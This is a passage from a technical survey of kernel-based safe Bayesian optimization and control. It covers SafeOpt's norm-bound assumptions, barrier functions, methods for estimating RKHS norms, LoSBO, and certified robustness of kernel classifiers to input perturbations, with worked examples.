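The exact rate depends on the range of inputs checked. According to the published description, the readings came from inputs between 0 and 1, but the check covered inputs from −2 to 2. Far from the readings, the band is ±2, while a function of norm 10 can reach 10, so some of the failures may have occurred where there were no data.

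When a function leaves the confidence band, SafeOpt becomes unsafe only if the error makes an unsafe setting look safe and SafeOpt then tries that setting. Fiedler and colleagues therefore ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function of norm 10, with the safety threshold slightly below the function's average value. SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs with β = 2, and in none with a valid β and the true norm. When they kept the valid formula for β but used a norm bound of 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, 1,338 runs were unsafe.

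Their text presents these as results for a single function, but their summary table reveals that they are the worst results among 100 functions. The averages are much lower:

| Choice of β | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Valid formula, norm bound 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
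| Valid formula, true norm 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Valid formula, norm bound 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

(Final performance is the height of the chosen setting above the threshold, as a share of the greatest height possible.)

One function is enough to refute the claim that β = 2 is safe in general, but we can't infer from it how often real controllers would fail. The failure rate depends on the norm, and Fiedler and colleagues chose a norm of 10. For such functions the valid formula gives a β of at least 10, so a guess of 2 is at most a fifth of the valid value. For a function of norm 1, the same guess might be adequate. We also can't infer from the result for a norm bound of 2.5 what would happen with a bound that is only 10% too small.

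If SafeOpt failed on a function in 0.03% of runs, 10,000 runs would include at least one failure about 95% of the time. The zero failure counts therefore suggest a failure rate well below the permitted 1%. But the simulation gave SafeOpt the true norm, the true kernel and a slope limit computed from the function itself, none of which an engineer has, so the counts confirm only that the theorem and the code work when the assumptions hold.

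Fiedler and colleagues also tried a Matérn kernel whose length scale was four times too long, and SafeOpt again became unsafe. The published rates are inconsistent, because the rate for the worst function (943 in 10,000) is lower than the rate across all runs (12.57%). The test therefore shows only that a wrong length scale can cause unsafe trials.

Choosing a very large norm bound for safety can keep more runs from starting, as the last two columns of the table show. With the true norm, 30% of runs never started, presumably because the error limits were too wide to prove any new setting safe. Doubling the norm bound raised this to 68%. An engineer therefore needs a bound that is valid and reasonably tight. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that engineers cannot currently derive such a bound reliably from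 what they usually know about a system.

The right method also depends on how serious a failure is. If a crash only wastes a trial, Fiedler and colleagues recommend algorithms that tolerate a few crashes, because these can try riskier settings and find better ones.

### Choosing safe actions with a learned model

In each trial, SafeOpt picks a setting, the machine runs for a few seconds, and SafeOpt receives a single score. A controller in operation, however, has to choose a new action many times a second, and whether an action is safe depends on the current state. Here the unknown function is the system's dynamics, which determine how the state changes under each action.

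A kernel model can learn the dynamics one component at a time. Each measurement records a state, an action and the resulting change, and the error bound gives the maximum difference between the predicted and true values of each component. The controller must then use these bounds to restrict its actions.

Control barrier functions are a common way to do this. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, use a function h of the state that is at least zero exactly where the system is safe. The controller must keep

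dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of decrease does too. With α(h) = 0.2h, for example, h can lose at most 20% of its current value per second, so it never reaches zero.

One of their simulations is a car with cruise control. The state has two variables, the speed v and the gap z to the car in front, and h = z − 1.8v, so the gap must be at least the distance the car covers in 1.8 seconds. Suppose the car is doing 24 metres per second, the car in front is doing 20, the gap is 60 metres and α(h) = 0.2h. Then h = 16.8, and h may fall by at most 3.36 per second. The gap shrinks by 4 metres per second, so with acceleration a the condition is

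−4 − 1.8a ≥ −3.36.

The car must brake at 0.36 metres per second squared or more. Suppose a learned model predicts the acceleration with an error of at most 0.3. The controller then adds 0.3 as a safety margin and brakes hard enough that the model predicts a deceleration of 0.66. This is safe whichever function within the error bound is the true one.

The general rule has the same form. The rate of change of h is the gradient of h times the rate of change of the state. By Cauchy–Schwarz, an error in the predicted rate of change of the state affects dh/dt by at most the length of the gradient times the length of the error. The constraint becomes

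(gradient of h) · m(x, u) − L·β·√(s₁² + … + sₙ²) ≥ −α(h),

where u is the action, L is a limit on the gradient's length, and s₁, …, sₙ are the posterior standard deviations of the components. Among the actions that satisfy it, the controller chooses the one closest to what its ordinary control program proposes. Engineers call this a safety filter, because the ordinary program can be anything, including a neural network.

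Computing the action is quick if the dynamics have the form f(x) + g(x)u, as they do for many machines. Capone and colleagues build this form into the kernel. The prediction is then linear in u, the variances are quadratic in u, and finding the closest safe action is a convex problem that a standard solver can handle.

### When no action is provably safe

A safety filter fails if no action satisfies the constraint. This is likely at the start, when there is little data on what the actions do. For example, if the data don't rule out that a car's brake has no effect, braking harder doesn't help, because the uncertainty grows in proportion to the force on the pedal. Most methods assume that some action always satisfies the constraint or that a backup controller can take over.

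Capone and colleagues instead let the controller experiment when it has no provably safe action left. It picks the action with the highest upper limit on dh/dt, the one that would be safest if the model's most optimistic estimate were right. It applies this action for a short time Δt, measures the result, updates the model and checks again. If the action works, h stops falling too fast. If it doesn't, the new measurement reduces the model's overestimate for that action.

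Capone and colleagues add a reserve to the constraint so that the controller starts experimenting well before the boundary. The individual experiments are not proven safe, so the guarantee depends on having enough distance left. The information gain limits how many experiments the model can need, and a known bound on the system's speed limits how far the state can move during each one. If Δt is short enough, the total movement is less than the remaining distance. (The theorem prints the condition on Δt with the inequality reversed.) Safety then holds with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the norm bounds are correct and that the real system always has an action that satisfies the barrier condition with a margin.

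In simulation, this worked for the two-variable car and for a quadrotor with ten state variables. Both started without a model of how their actions affect the state. The car needed about 6 seconds of experiments before the safety filter always had a solution, and the quadrotor needed about 2 seconds. Neither left its safe set. These runs took 100,000 measurements per second, far more than most robots can. In 100 further simulations per system at various measurement rates, some runs failed when measurements were less frequent, but fewer failed than with random experiments. The simulations used ten data points to tune the kernel, a step the theorem doesn't account for.

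### How errors accumulate over several steps

A barrier condition covers only the next instant, so the controller needs to bound only the current error. A suitable h is hard to find because every state must have an action that satisfies the condition, and the engineer must find h before knowing the dynamics. Without such a function, the controller has to predict several steps ahead and check that the whole path is safe.

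In a multi-step prediction, each step starts from a state that is already slightly wrong. Suppose the model's error in one step is at most e, and the real dynamics stretch the distance between two states by a factor of at most Λ per step. If the predicted state is off by E, the next one is off by at most ΛE + e. After T steps the error is at most

e(1 + Λ + Λ² + … + Λᵀ⁻¹).

For e = 0.01 and 20 steps, this is 0.05 if Λ = 0.8, 0.20 if Λ = 1 and 1.87 if Λ = 1.2. An unstable system can therefore make a very accurate model useless within a few dozen steps. The real situation can be worse, because the one-step error limit e grows if the predicted path leads away from the data.

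This calculation is also pessimistic because it lets the error at every step point in the worst direction, as if the dynamics could change during the run. The real dynamics are one fixed function. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead draws many complete functions from the Gaussian process, cuts each one off where it leaves the error bound, and simulates the controller on all of them. The controller may run on the real system only if it is safe on every sampled function.

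Vignola and colleagues use a weaker definition of safety than SafeOpt's. Each state and action has a cost, and the expected total cost of a run must not exceed a limit. A single run can still exceed the limit, as long as the average over runs stays within it. They leave safety in every state to future work.

They avoid the exponential growth in Λ by assuming that the system has Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every state variable. A small error in the dynamics is then partly hidden by the noise. If the centre of the next state's distribution moves by a distance D, the probability of any outcome changes by less than D/σ. Each of the T steps can cause such a change, and each change can affect the cost of up to T later steps. If at least one sampled function is within ζ of the truth in each of n state variables, and the cost per step is at most C, it is enough to lower the cost limit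 by

ζ√n · T²C/σ.

The margin grows with the square of the number of steps, which is much slower than exponential growth but still demanding. With four state variables, 100 steps, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, the margin is 200,000ζ. The total cost can't exceed 100, and keeping the margin to 1 requires a sampled function within 0.000005 of the truth everywhere. For B = 3 and a 99% chance of drawing such a function, the formula for the number of samples gives at least 300 million, even before it accounts for the required closeness.

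Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that this number can be large but report that far fewer samples were enough in practice. They tested the Gaussian process version in simulation on two standard problems, swinging up a pendulum (two physical state variables) and a pole on a cart (four). Over five repetitions, the method stayed within the cost limit throughout training and came close to the best possible performance. A version that checked only the model's mean prediction broke the limit in both problems. These results support checking many plausible functions, although the number of samples probably did not meet the theorem's conditions.

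Another experiment used the method to drive a remote-controlled race car around a stack of tyres to a goal. The car's controller acted 60 times a second on a 45-dimensional observation of recent measurements. This experiment replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, so no error bound applied. After initial training on recorded drives, the car improved its driving and stayed within the cost limit in all three repetitions, while the version that used only the average estimate had more costly collisions. The result is promising for the algorithm but gives no evidence about kernel guarantees.

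### Kernel-based safety barriers

Sometimes the controller already exists and the engineer only wants to know how likely it is to stay safe. Schön, Zhong and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Learning of Safety Barriers*, address this for systems with random disturbances and unknown dynamics. They look for a function V of the state, called a barrier, that is never negative and has three properties:

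- V is at most η at every possible starting state.
- V is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
- From any state, the expected value of V rises by at most c in one step.

Low values of V are good here, unlike low values of h above. If such a function exists, the probability of staying safe for T steps is at least 1 − (η + cT). To prove this, we stop the system when it first becomes unsafe. After T steps, the expected value of V is at most η + cT. V is at least 1 in every run that became unsafe and at least 0 in the others, so the probability of becoming unsafe is at most this expected value.

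The first two properties don't involve the dynamics, but the third requires the expected value of V at the next state. Let μ(x) be the average of the bumps k(·, x⁺) over the possible next states x⁺ from x. By the reproducing property, this expected value is the inner product of V with μ(x). Kernel ridge regression estimates μ from recorded transitions, and the estimated expectation is a weighted sum of the values of V at the recorded next states.

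If the estimate of μ is within ε of the truth in the appropriate RKHS norm, Cauchy–Schwarz limits the error in the expected value of V to ε‖V‖√k(x, x), so the third property needs that much extra margin. The engineer designs V and can therefore compute ‖V‖, so the unknown quantity is now ε. Schön and colleagues assume that ε is known, but they note that the available formulas for it are far too conservative and that users often choose it by hand. A hand-picked ε leaves the guarantee as uncertain as a guessed β does.

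They tested the method on two simulated systems, with 1,000 recorded transitions each. The first has two state variables, and its starting region lies very close to the unsafe regions. For five steps and ε = 0.001, a barrier with 71 coefficients certified a safety probability of at least 36.3%. A more flexible barrier with 199 coefficients raised this to 50.0%. Simulating the system 10,000 times gave an estimate of 85% to 88%, but all the simulations began at the same state, while the certificate covers the whole starting region. The gap between 50% and 85% therefore overstates how conservative the certificate is if other starting states are more dangerous.

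The certified probability falls quickly over longer periods. The better barrier has η = 0.263 and c = 0.047, so each additional step lowers the probability by 4.7 percentage points, leaving only about 3% after 15 steps. A barrier computed for the longer period might give a higher probability.

The second system is a car overtaking another, with three state variables (two for position and one for heading) and a neural network controller with two layers of 200 units. The method treats the controller as part of the unknown dynamics, so it does not need to analyse the network separately. With ε = 0, which assumes that the estimate from 1,000 transitions is exactly right, Schön and colleagues certified a safety probability of 53.7% over five steps, or 2.5 seconds of driving. Raising ε to 0.021 reduced this to 5.07%, because the estimated barrier value then had to fall by about 0.9 in each step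 to allow for error in the estimate. The calculation checks the barrier on a grid of 70 × 70 × 70 points, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

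## Finding a bound on the unknown function's norm, or doing without one

An engineer can choose a cautious kernel and test a sensor's noise on the bench, but has no comparable test for finding the norm bound B. Most theorists assume that B is known. Teutsch and colleagues list six earlier works that do so, and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) assumes that the user knows the exact norm. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that practitioners still usually guess β instead.

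This makes B the weakest part of the safety argument. If B is too small, the guarantee does not hold, and the readings may not reveal that.

### Why data give only a lower limit

In the two-point example, the smallest-norm function that fits the readings f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0.5 has a norm of 1.009, so the unknown function's norm is at least that.

The readings set no upper limit on the function's norm. We can add a bump that is zero at both inputs and has height 1 at x = 0.5. The new function has the same readings and a norm of at least 5.8. If the bump has height 10, the norm is at least 57. More readings leave narrower gaps between inputs, but a narrower bump can still fit into them. Noise also weakens the lower limit on the norm. If each reading can be wrong by 0.1, a function of norm 0.9 fits the readings.

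Guessing too small a bound B can lead to unsafe trials, and guessing too large a one can stop exploration. In the simulations described earlier, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings when B was a quarter of the true norm. Now suppose that ten trials at one setting give an average performance of 2, with R = σ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and a threshold of 1.5. With B = 3, the determinant bound guarantees a performance of at least 1.78 at that setting. With B = 20, it guarantees only 1.24, which is below the threshold, so the engineer can't confirm that the setting or its neighbours are safe, and exploration stops.

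### Why engineering knowledge rarely supplies the number

Fiedler and colleagues checked whether any known formula for the norm could turn an engineer's knowledge into a value of B. The formula Σ aᵢ²/μᵢ requires all the function's coefficients in the kernel's eigenfunctions. The Fourier formula requires the function's whole spectrum, including frequencies too high for the trials to resolve. Other formulas work for any kernel, but they use exact function values at finitely many inputs, and numerical methods based on them generally give only lower bounds on the norm.

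Fiedler and colleagues know of no non-trivial case in which someone has derived the norm bound B from realistic assumptions. They also do not accept a "very conservative" guess as a solution, because engineers cannot judge which values would be conservative.

There is at least one simple case where the derivation works. For the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 and one input between 0 and T,

‖f‖² = ½(f(0)² + f(T)²) + ½ ∫ (ℓf'(x)² + f(x)²/ℓ) dx.

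Suppose the performance always lies between −3 and 3, its slope never exceeds 4, T = 1 and ℓ = 0.5. The squared norm is then at most 9 + ½(8 + 18) = 22, so B = 4.7 is valid. This calculation doesn't carry over to smoother Matérn kernels or to several inputs, because the norm then also depends on higher derivatives, and engineers seldom have limits on those.

Fiedler (2025), in *Contributions to Kernel Methods in Systems and Control*, points out that most kernel methods don't need a bound on the norm. In ordinary learning theory, the norm affects how fast a method learns, but the algorithm doesn't need its value to run. Fiedler suspects that for linear systems, engineers' knowledge of the frequency response might eventually yield a bound.

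### Estimating the norm from random functions

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) replaces the guess with an estimate updated after every trial. The method generates thousands of random functions that agree with the readings up to noise. In the paper's examples, each function is a sum of 100 bumps. The bumps centred at the tried settings have coefficients that fit the readings, and the rest have random centres and random coefficients between −1 and 1.

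The norm of such a sum is easy to compute. Tokmak and colleagues average the norms and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random numbers strays from its expected value. Any B at least this large exceeds the true norm with a chosen probability, if the true norm is no larger than the expected norm of the random functions.

For a function of norm 1, the required B was 5.71 after 5 samples, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The first figure comes mostly from the user's settings. The square of a random coefficient between −1 and 1 averages 1/3, so a sum of 100 such bumps has an expected squared norm of about 33, or a norm of about 5.8. If the true function had a norm of 50 because of a spike between the five samples, the readings and the estimate would be the same. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that some functions violate their assumption and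 leave a proof of safety to later work.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, provide such a proof for a different estimate. They generate 1,000 random functions, sort them by norm, discard some of the largest (just under 80 at most, with their settings) and take the largest remaining norm as B. They assume that the true function's norm is drawn from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. Then, with 99% confidence, B is at least as large as the true function's norm with a probability of at least 90%. Since the error bound itself holds with 99% probability, the guarantee that all trials are safe holds with a probability of 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. An engineer can require a higher probability, but this makes B larger.

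Tokmak and colleagues concede that their assumption is essentially Bayesian. The machine has one fixed performance function, and nobody can sample from the distribution that produced it, so the engineer has to guess a distribution instead of B. In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate was too small for two of them. This result is weak evidence about other kinds of function, because the test functions and the random functions used for the estimate were both weighted sums of bumps.

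On a function of norm 5, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings when the norm bound B was set to 1 and missed the best setting when B was 25. The new method found the best setting without trying any unsafe ones. It also improved the controller of a real pendulum in 30 trials, none of which were unsafe.

Part of the improvement came from using local norms. The norm of a function restricted to a small region is never larger than its norm on the whole range, and can be much smaller, because performance often changes fastest near instability. Suppose a controller with setting a multiplies an initial deviation of 1 by a at every step. After 1,000 steps the deviation is a¹⁰⁰⁰, whose slope in a is 1,000 at a = 1 and nearly zero at a = 0.9. A local norm lets the engineer explore faster around 0.9, but the engineer can't detect the steep rise near 1 from trials there.

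### Extrapolating from denser and denser samples

Sometimes the unknown function is a computer program. For example, an engineer may want a faster kernel model to replace a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. The engineer can evaluate the original controller at any number of inputs, without noise or danger. Wenzel and colleagues estimate the function's norm in this situation.

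With f₀ again as the interpolant through the current samples,

‖f‖² = ‖f₀‖² + ‖f − f₀‖².

The first term on the right is computable, and the second shrinks as the samples become denser. Wenzel and colleagues prove that for Matérn and similar kernels, the second term shrinks at least as fast as a power of the sample spacing Δ if f is somewhat smoother than RKHS membership requires. In terms of eigenvalues, membership requires Σ aᵢ²/μᵢᵗ to be finite for t = 1, and this result requires it to be finite for some t above 1, though the user doesn't need to know the value of t.

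Their first algorithm computes ‖f₀‖² for increasingly dense samples and fits the curve c − c'Δᵇ to the results, where Δ is the sample spacing. The curve equals c at zero spacing, so the estimate of the norm is √c.

For the kernel min(x, x') and f(x) = x², the squared norm of the interpolant through evenly spaced samples on the unit interval is exactly 4/3 − Δ²/3, where Δ is the spacing. Spacings of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 give 1.2500, 1.3125 and 1.3281. The second increase is a quarter of the first, and if this pattern continues, the values approach 4/3, the true squared norm.

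The second algorithm is meant to give an upper bound on the function's norm. It keeps the old samples at each refinement and measures the norm of the change in the interpolant. These changes are orthogonal, so their squared norms add up. The algorithm fits a power law to the changes, sums the fitted values over infinitely many refinements and adds the squared norm of the first interpolant.

Wenzel and colleagues tested both algorithms on six functions of one input, with up to 513 samples, and three functions of two inputs, with up to 6,561. For the one-input functions they could also calculate the true norms. The results for sin(2πx) on the interval from −1 to 1 were:

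| Matérn kernel | First algorithm | Second algorithm | True norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν = 1/2 | 4.49859 | 4.49873 | 4.49880 |
| ν = 3/2 | 21.18989 | 21.28833 | 21.19207 |
| ν = 5/2 | 64.73353 | 65.03068 | 64.68946 |

Where the true norm was known and finite, every estimate was within 0.6% of it. Wenzel and colleagues write that the second algorithm always gave an upper bound, but its estimate in the first row is too low by 0.00007. The error is tiny, but an engineer should still add a margin. B also has to match the kernel, since the same sine wave has a norm of 4.5 under one kernel and 65 under another.

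The extra smoothness doesn't rule out features that all the samples miss. Adding a triangular bump 0.1 high and 0.01 wide to x² between two neighbouring samples leaves the three squared norms above unchanged, so the extrapolated norm is still 1.15, but the true norm is now 2.31. The new function satisfies the smoothness condition, but its interpolants will show the bump only once the samples are dense enough to hit it. Wenzel and colleagues accept that with finitely many samples their algorithms are partly heuristic.

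They also applied the first algorithm to a controller for a chemical reactor and obtained a norm estimate of 45.96. They then fitted an interpolant to 50 random samples, and its error never exceeded 45.96 times the power function on a grid of 10,000 points. This test is lenient, because an estimate well below the true norm can also pass it for a particular set of samples.

Dense sampling limits the method to a few inputs. The spacing that required 6,561 samples with two inputs would require 2.8 × 10¹¹ with six. The algorithms also don't cover the Gaussian kernel, because the necessary theory is missing. When tuning a real machine, the main obstacle is that the engineer can't sample densely before knowing which settings are safe. A simulator can supply the samples, but the real function's norm may exceed the simulated function's norm by as much as the norm of the simulator's error.

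### Deciding safety from a slope limit

Fiedler and colleagues remove B from the safety decision altogether. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), needs a limit L on the slope of the performance function and a limit E on the error in each reading. If a trial at xₜ gave the reading y, the algorithm counts x as safe when

y − E − L·d(xₜ, x) ≥ h,

where h is the safety threshold and d is ordinary distance (not the kernel distance).

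The proof takes two steps. The reading y is at most E too high, so f(xₜ) ≥ y − E. Performance falls by at most L·d(xₜ, x) between xₜ and x, so f(x) ≥ y − E − L·d(xₜ, x) ≥ h. If L and E are correct, every trial is certain to be safe, not just safe with high probability.

In the controller example, if L = 4.24 per bandwidth, E = 0.1, the threshold is 1.5 and the reading is 2, then every setting within (2 − 0.1 − 1.5)/4.24 ≈ 0.094 bandwidths of the measured one is safe.

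LoSBO still uses a kernel model to decide which of the safe settings to try next. The engineer can change the length scale or β during the experiment, because a poor choice wastes trials but can't make them unsafe.

Fiedler and colleagues ran LoSBO in the same simulations as SafeOpt, with 20 trials per run, and it never tried an unsafe setting. It failed to start in 0.018% of runs, compared with 30.40% for SafeOpt with the true norm, and its final performance was 90.90%, compared with 82.45%. It could explore with β = 2, which would have been unsafe in SafeOpt. But the researchers again took the slope limit L from the test functions and added 10%, so the simulations didn't test LoSBO with a limit that an engineer could obtain.

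They set E to twice the true noise limit to avoid false alarms. A setting just above the threshold is safe, but a noisy reading there can fall below the threshold and trigger an emergency stop. With the doubled E, every newly admitted setting is far enough above the threshold that no reading falls below it.

LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of eventually finding the best reachable setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores badly in some contrived cases, though they saw none. They also propose a variant without a grid, LoS-GP-UCB. Its safe set is a union of balls around the tried settings, and it searches each ball for the setting with the highest upper limit. This makes it practical for more parameters than SafeOpt can handle.

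But L must also be known or estimated. Tokmak and colleagues argue that L and the noise limit are usually unknown, and that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. They are right about estimation from data, because the function could have a spike of any slope or norm between two trials.

Fiedler and colleagues reply that an engineer can derive L from physics or a detailed simulation and, because L is a rate of change, can judge whether its value is plausible. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* also suggests simulation or a sensitivity analysis, but warns that finding L "is not trivial". It cites one application of the approach, to a car's steering controller.

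The slope limit has two further advantages. The original SafeOpt needs L as well as B, so LoSBO drops one assumption and adds only the limit on noise. And if the performance function is continuous, L has to hold only where performance is above the threshold. Between xₜ and any unsafe setting, performance must first fall from f(xₜ) to h, and the settings over which it falls are all safe. L therefore need not cover a steep drop below the threshold, although such a drop can make the norm over the whole range very large. The slope near the edge of the safe region still matters, and in the example of the growing deviation it was far steeper than in the interior.

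Normally distributed noise is unbounded, but the engineer can set the limit E to four standard deviations. The chance that at least one of 20 readings is too high by more than E is then below 0.07%.

Fiedler extends the idea to other known geometric properties, such as that a function never decreases or that its graph lies between two given lines. Such knowledge can be much more powerful than a slope limit. For example, if performance never decreases as a setting increases, a single reading of at least h + E proves that every higher value of that setting is safe.

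### Choosing a method and testing the decision

If the function is a program with one or two inputs, Wenzel and colleagues' second algorithm is the natural choice. The engineer should sample more densely until the estimate stops changing much, and the final spacing should be finer than any feature the function could plausibly have.

For a real machine, the engineer should first look for a slope limit justified by physics and a noise limit from the sensor's specification. If both exist, LoSBO gives the clearest guarantee. If only a simulator is available, the engineer can use it to estimate L or B, with a margin for the simulator's error. The random-function methods suit cases where the machine resembles a known population and a guarantee of around 90% is enough. Without any of these, the engineer has no guarantee and should run only experiments in which a failure is acceptable.

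Whichever method supplied B, we can work out how wrong it may be before a particular decision changes. For noise-free readings, the largest B at which the bound still confirms a setting x as safe is

√(‖f₀‖² + ((f₀(x) − h)/P(x))²),

provided that f₀(x) is above h. We call this the critical norm. It is the smallest norm of any function that fits the readings and falls to the threshold at x.

In the two-point example with a threshold of 0.5, the critical norm is 8.2 at x = 0.1, 3.1 at x = 0.3 and 2.1 at x = 0.5. With B = 2, all three settings count as safe. The guarantee at x = 0.5 fails if the true norm is 6% above B, while the guarantee at x = 0.1 holds even if the true norm is four times B. An engineer who doubts B should therefore try x = 0.1 first.

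For noisy readings and the determinant bound, the critical norm is (m(x) − h)/s(x) minus the noise term of β. In the earlier example of ten trials at one setting, it is 11.7, so the bound confirmed that setting with B = 3 but not with B = 20. For LoSBO, the corresponding quantity is the critical slope, (y − E − h)/d(xₜ, x).

The engineer can calculate these figures before each trial and require, say, a critical norm of at least twice B. After each trial, the engineer should recompute the smallest norm that fits the readings. If that norm rises close to B, B is probably too small, and the engineer should increase B and recompute the safe set before the next trial.

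## Certifying predictions against perturbed inputs

The safety decisions so far needed an assumed norm bound B because they concerned an unknown function. A fitted kernel model has a known norm, so the difference bound limits how much its output can change when its input changes, without assuming B. The input change might come from a worn sensor or from an adversary searching for the small disturbance that does the most damage.

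A certificate is a computed proof that a prediction cannot change under any disturbance of a stated kind and size. It does not prove that the prediction is correct. A model that labels every controller setting "safe" is useless, yet its predictions can be certified against disturbances of any size. Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of labelled test inputs for which the prediction is both correct and certified at a chosen disturbance radius.

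### From kernel distance to a certified radius

Suppose the sign of a fitted model f decides between two classes. For the sign to differ between x and x', the output has to move by at least |f(x)|. By the difference bound, it moves by at most ‖f‖ · d(x, x'), where d is the kernel distance. The sign is therefore the same at every x' with

d(x, x') < q, where q = |f(x)|/‖f‖.

For a Gaussian kernel with length scale ℓ, d² is 2 − 2exp(−r²/2ℓ²) at distance r, so the certified radius is

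r = ℓ√(2 ln(2/(2 − q²))).

With more than two classes, the model picks the class j with the highest score fⱼ. The same argument gives a radius for the difference between the winning score and each other score, and the smallest of these radii is the certificate.

The two-point model fitted earlier, with ℓ = 1, can serve as a sign classifier. Its value at x = 0.5 is 0.824 and its norm is 1.009, so q = 0.817 and the certified radius is 0.90. We can also find exactly where this model changes sign, by solving

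1.102 exp(−x²/2) = 0.169 exp(−(x − 1)²/2).

The only solution is x ≈ 2.38, which is 1.88 away. The certificate is valid, but it covers less than half the distance over which the prediction is stable.

Part of the gap is avoidable. The function that changes fastest between two inputs takes opposite values at them, so no function can fall from 0.824 to exactly 0 as fast as the difference bound allows. A better certificate uses the interpolation formula, with f(x) as a noise-free reading and ‖f‖ as the norm bound. For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, the sign of f(x') is then fixed wherever k(x, x')² > 1 − q². This raises the certified radius to 1.05, the largest that can be proved from the value and the norm alone.

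The size of the perturbation that can be certified also depends on the kernel. With q = 0.1, the first formula certifies perturbations of up to 0.10 length scales for the Gaussian kernel, 0.06 for the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 and only 0.005 for ν = 1/2. Functions in a rougher kernel's space can change more over a short distance, so choosing a low Matérn order to allow for kinks usually makes the certificates much smaller.

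A stable prediction is not necessarily correct. At x = 1.4, the edge of the certified region, the model's value is 0.26, which is positive as certified. But if B = 2, the error bound puts the true function between −0.27 and 0.79 there, so it could be negative. To the right of x = 0.5, the error bound guarantees that the true function is positive only as far as x = 1.26. If B is too small, even that guarantee is invalid, although the certificate for the model still holds.

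### Measuring the slope near the input

The norm reflects variation everywhere, but a certificate at x depends only on how steep the model is near x. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) use this local slope in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. For a chosen radius R, they find an upper bound on the slope of the difference between the winning score and a rival's within distance R of x, then divide the gap between the two scores at x by this bound. The prediction is stable within R or this quotient, whichever is smaller, and a search over R finds the largest certified distance. The argument works for any differentiable classifier, including a neural network.

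The hard step is bounding the slope. For a Gaussian kernel, the squared slope is a sum over all pairs of data points, and Hein and Andriushchenko bound each term separately. The terms can't all reach their worst values at the same input, so the total overestimates the squared slope, and they describe their bound as "not very tight". On the two-point model, it certifies a smaller perturbation than the kernel distance does.

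*Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Shi and colleagues, 2020) uses the fact that the derivatives of a Gaussian kernel model are also in the RKHS. The value bound then implies that the slope in any direction is at most the RKHS norm of the derivative in that direction. The largest of these norms can be computed from the largest eigenvalue of a matrix with one row per input variable.

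| Certificate for the two-point model at x = 0.5 | Radius |
|---|---|
| Hein and Andriushchenko's formula | 0.64 |
| Norm of the derivative | 0.74 |
| Norm as a slope limit | 0.82 |
| Kernel distance | 0.90 |
| Norm and value combined | 1.05 |
| Steepest slope of the model, 0.679 | 1.21 |
| Actual distance to the sign change | 1.88 |

The steepest slope is easy to find here because there is only one input variable. With many variables, finding it requires searching a function with many local peaks, and a search that stops at any peak but the highest gives an invalid certificate.

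For other models, a different method can give the tightest limit. On random Gaussian kernel models built from images of handwritten digits, Cranko and colleagues found that the derivative norm gave a much tighter limit than the function's own norm. Some of that advantage may come from a loose comparison, because they multiply ‖f‖ by the larger of 1/ℓ and 1, although the kernel distance justifies 1/ℓ for every length scale. An engineer can compute both limits and use the smaller.

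### Penalising slope during training

An engineer can also train a model to have larger certificates. The usual penalty ‖f‖² lowers the slope, but it also penalizes higher derivatives, which Hein and Andriushchenko consider irrelevant to robustness. Their Cross-Lipschitz penalty instead takes the gradients of the class scores at each training point and averages the squared length of their difference over all pairs of classes. For a kernel model, this penalty is convex in the coefficients, so every local minimum of the training objective is still a global one.

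They tested it on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Compared with the usual penalty, it lowered the kernel model's test error and increased the disturbance needed to change its predictions. The certified radii were smaller than those of neural networks with one hidden layer. They attribute this mostly to the loose kernel bound. Each certificate for a model with 60,000 centres requires summing over 3.6 billion pairs, so they computed certificates only for the best parameter settings.

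One test image, a 1, shows why a larger certified radius is not always better. A network trained with weight decay changed its answer after a disturbance of length 1.2, when the image still clearly showed a 1. A network trained with the Cross-Lipschitz penalty changed its answer to 8 only after a disturbance of length 2.6. By then the image lay on the boundary between a 1 and an 8, so the change was reasonable. A certificate extending well beyond that point would have wrongly guaranteed the answer 1 for images that look like an 8.

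Cranko and colleagues relate slope penalties to distributional robustness, which means limiting a model's average loss over a set of possible data distributions. If an adversary moves the data by an average distance of at most r, the average loss rises by at most r times the steepest slope of the loss as a function of the input. For example, if the average loss is 0.10, the steepest slope is 2 and r = 0.05, the average loss after the move is at most 0.20. This bound is exact for losses that are convex in the input. The same penalty also covers an adversary who can move every input by up to r, because the average distance is then still at most r.

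They also trained Gaussian kernel models under a slope limit of 100 and attacked them with disturbances of length 1 to 6. On three image data sets, the models kept higher accuracy than networks with three hidden layers and a controlled slope. On CIFAR-10, one of the three, the attacks changed 512 features computed by another network rather than the pixels. These tests measure resistance to particular attacks. Under the slope limit, certifying a prediction against even a disturbance of length 1 would require the top two scores to differ by about 140.

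### Moving the adversary into feature space

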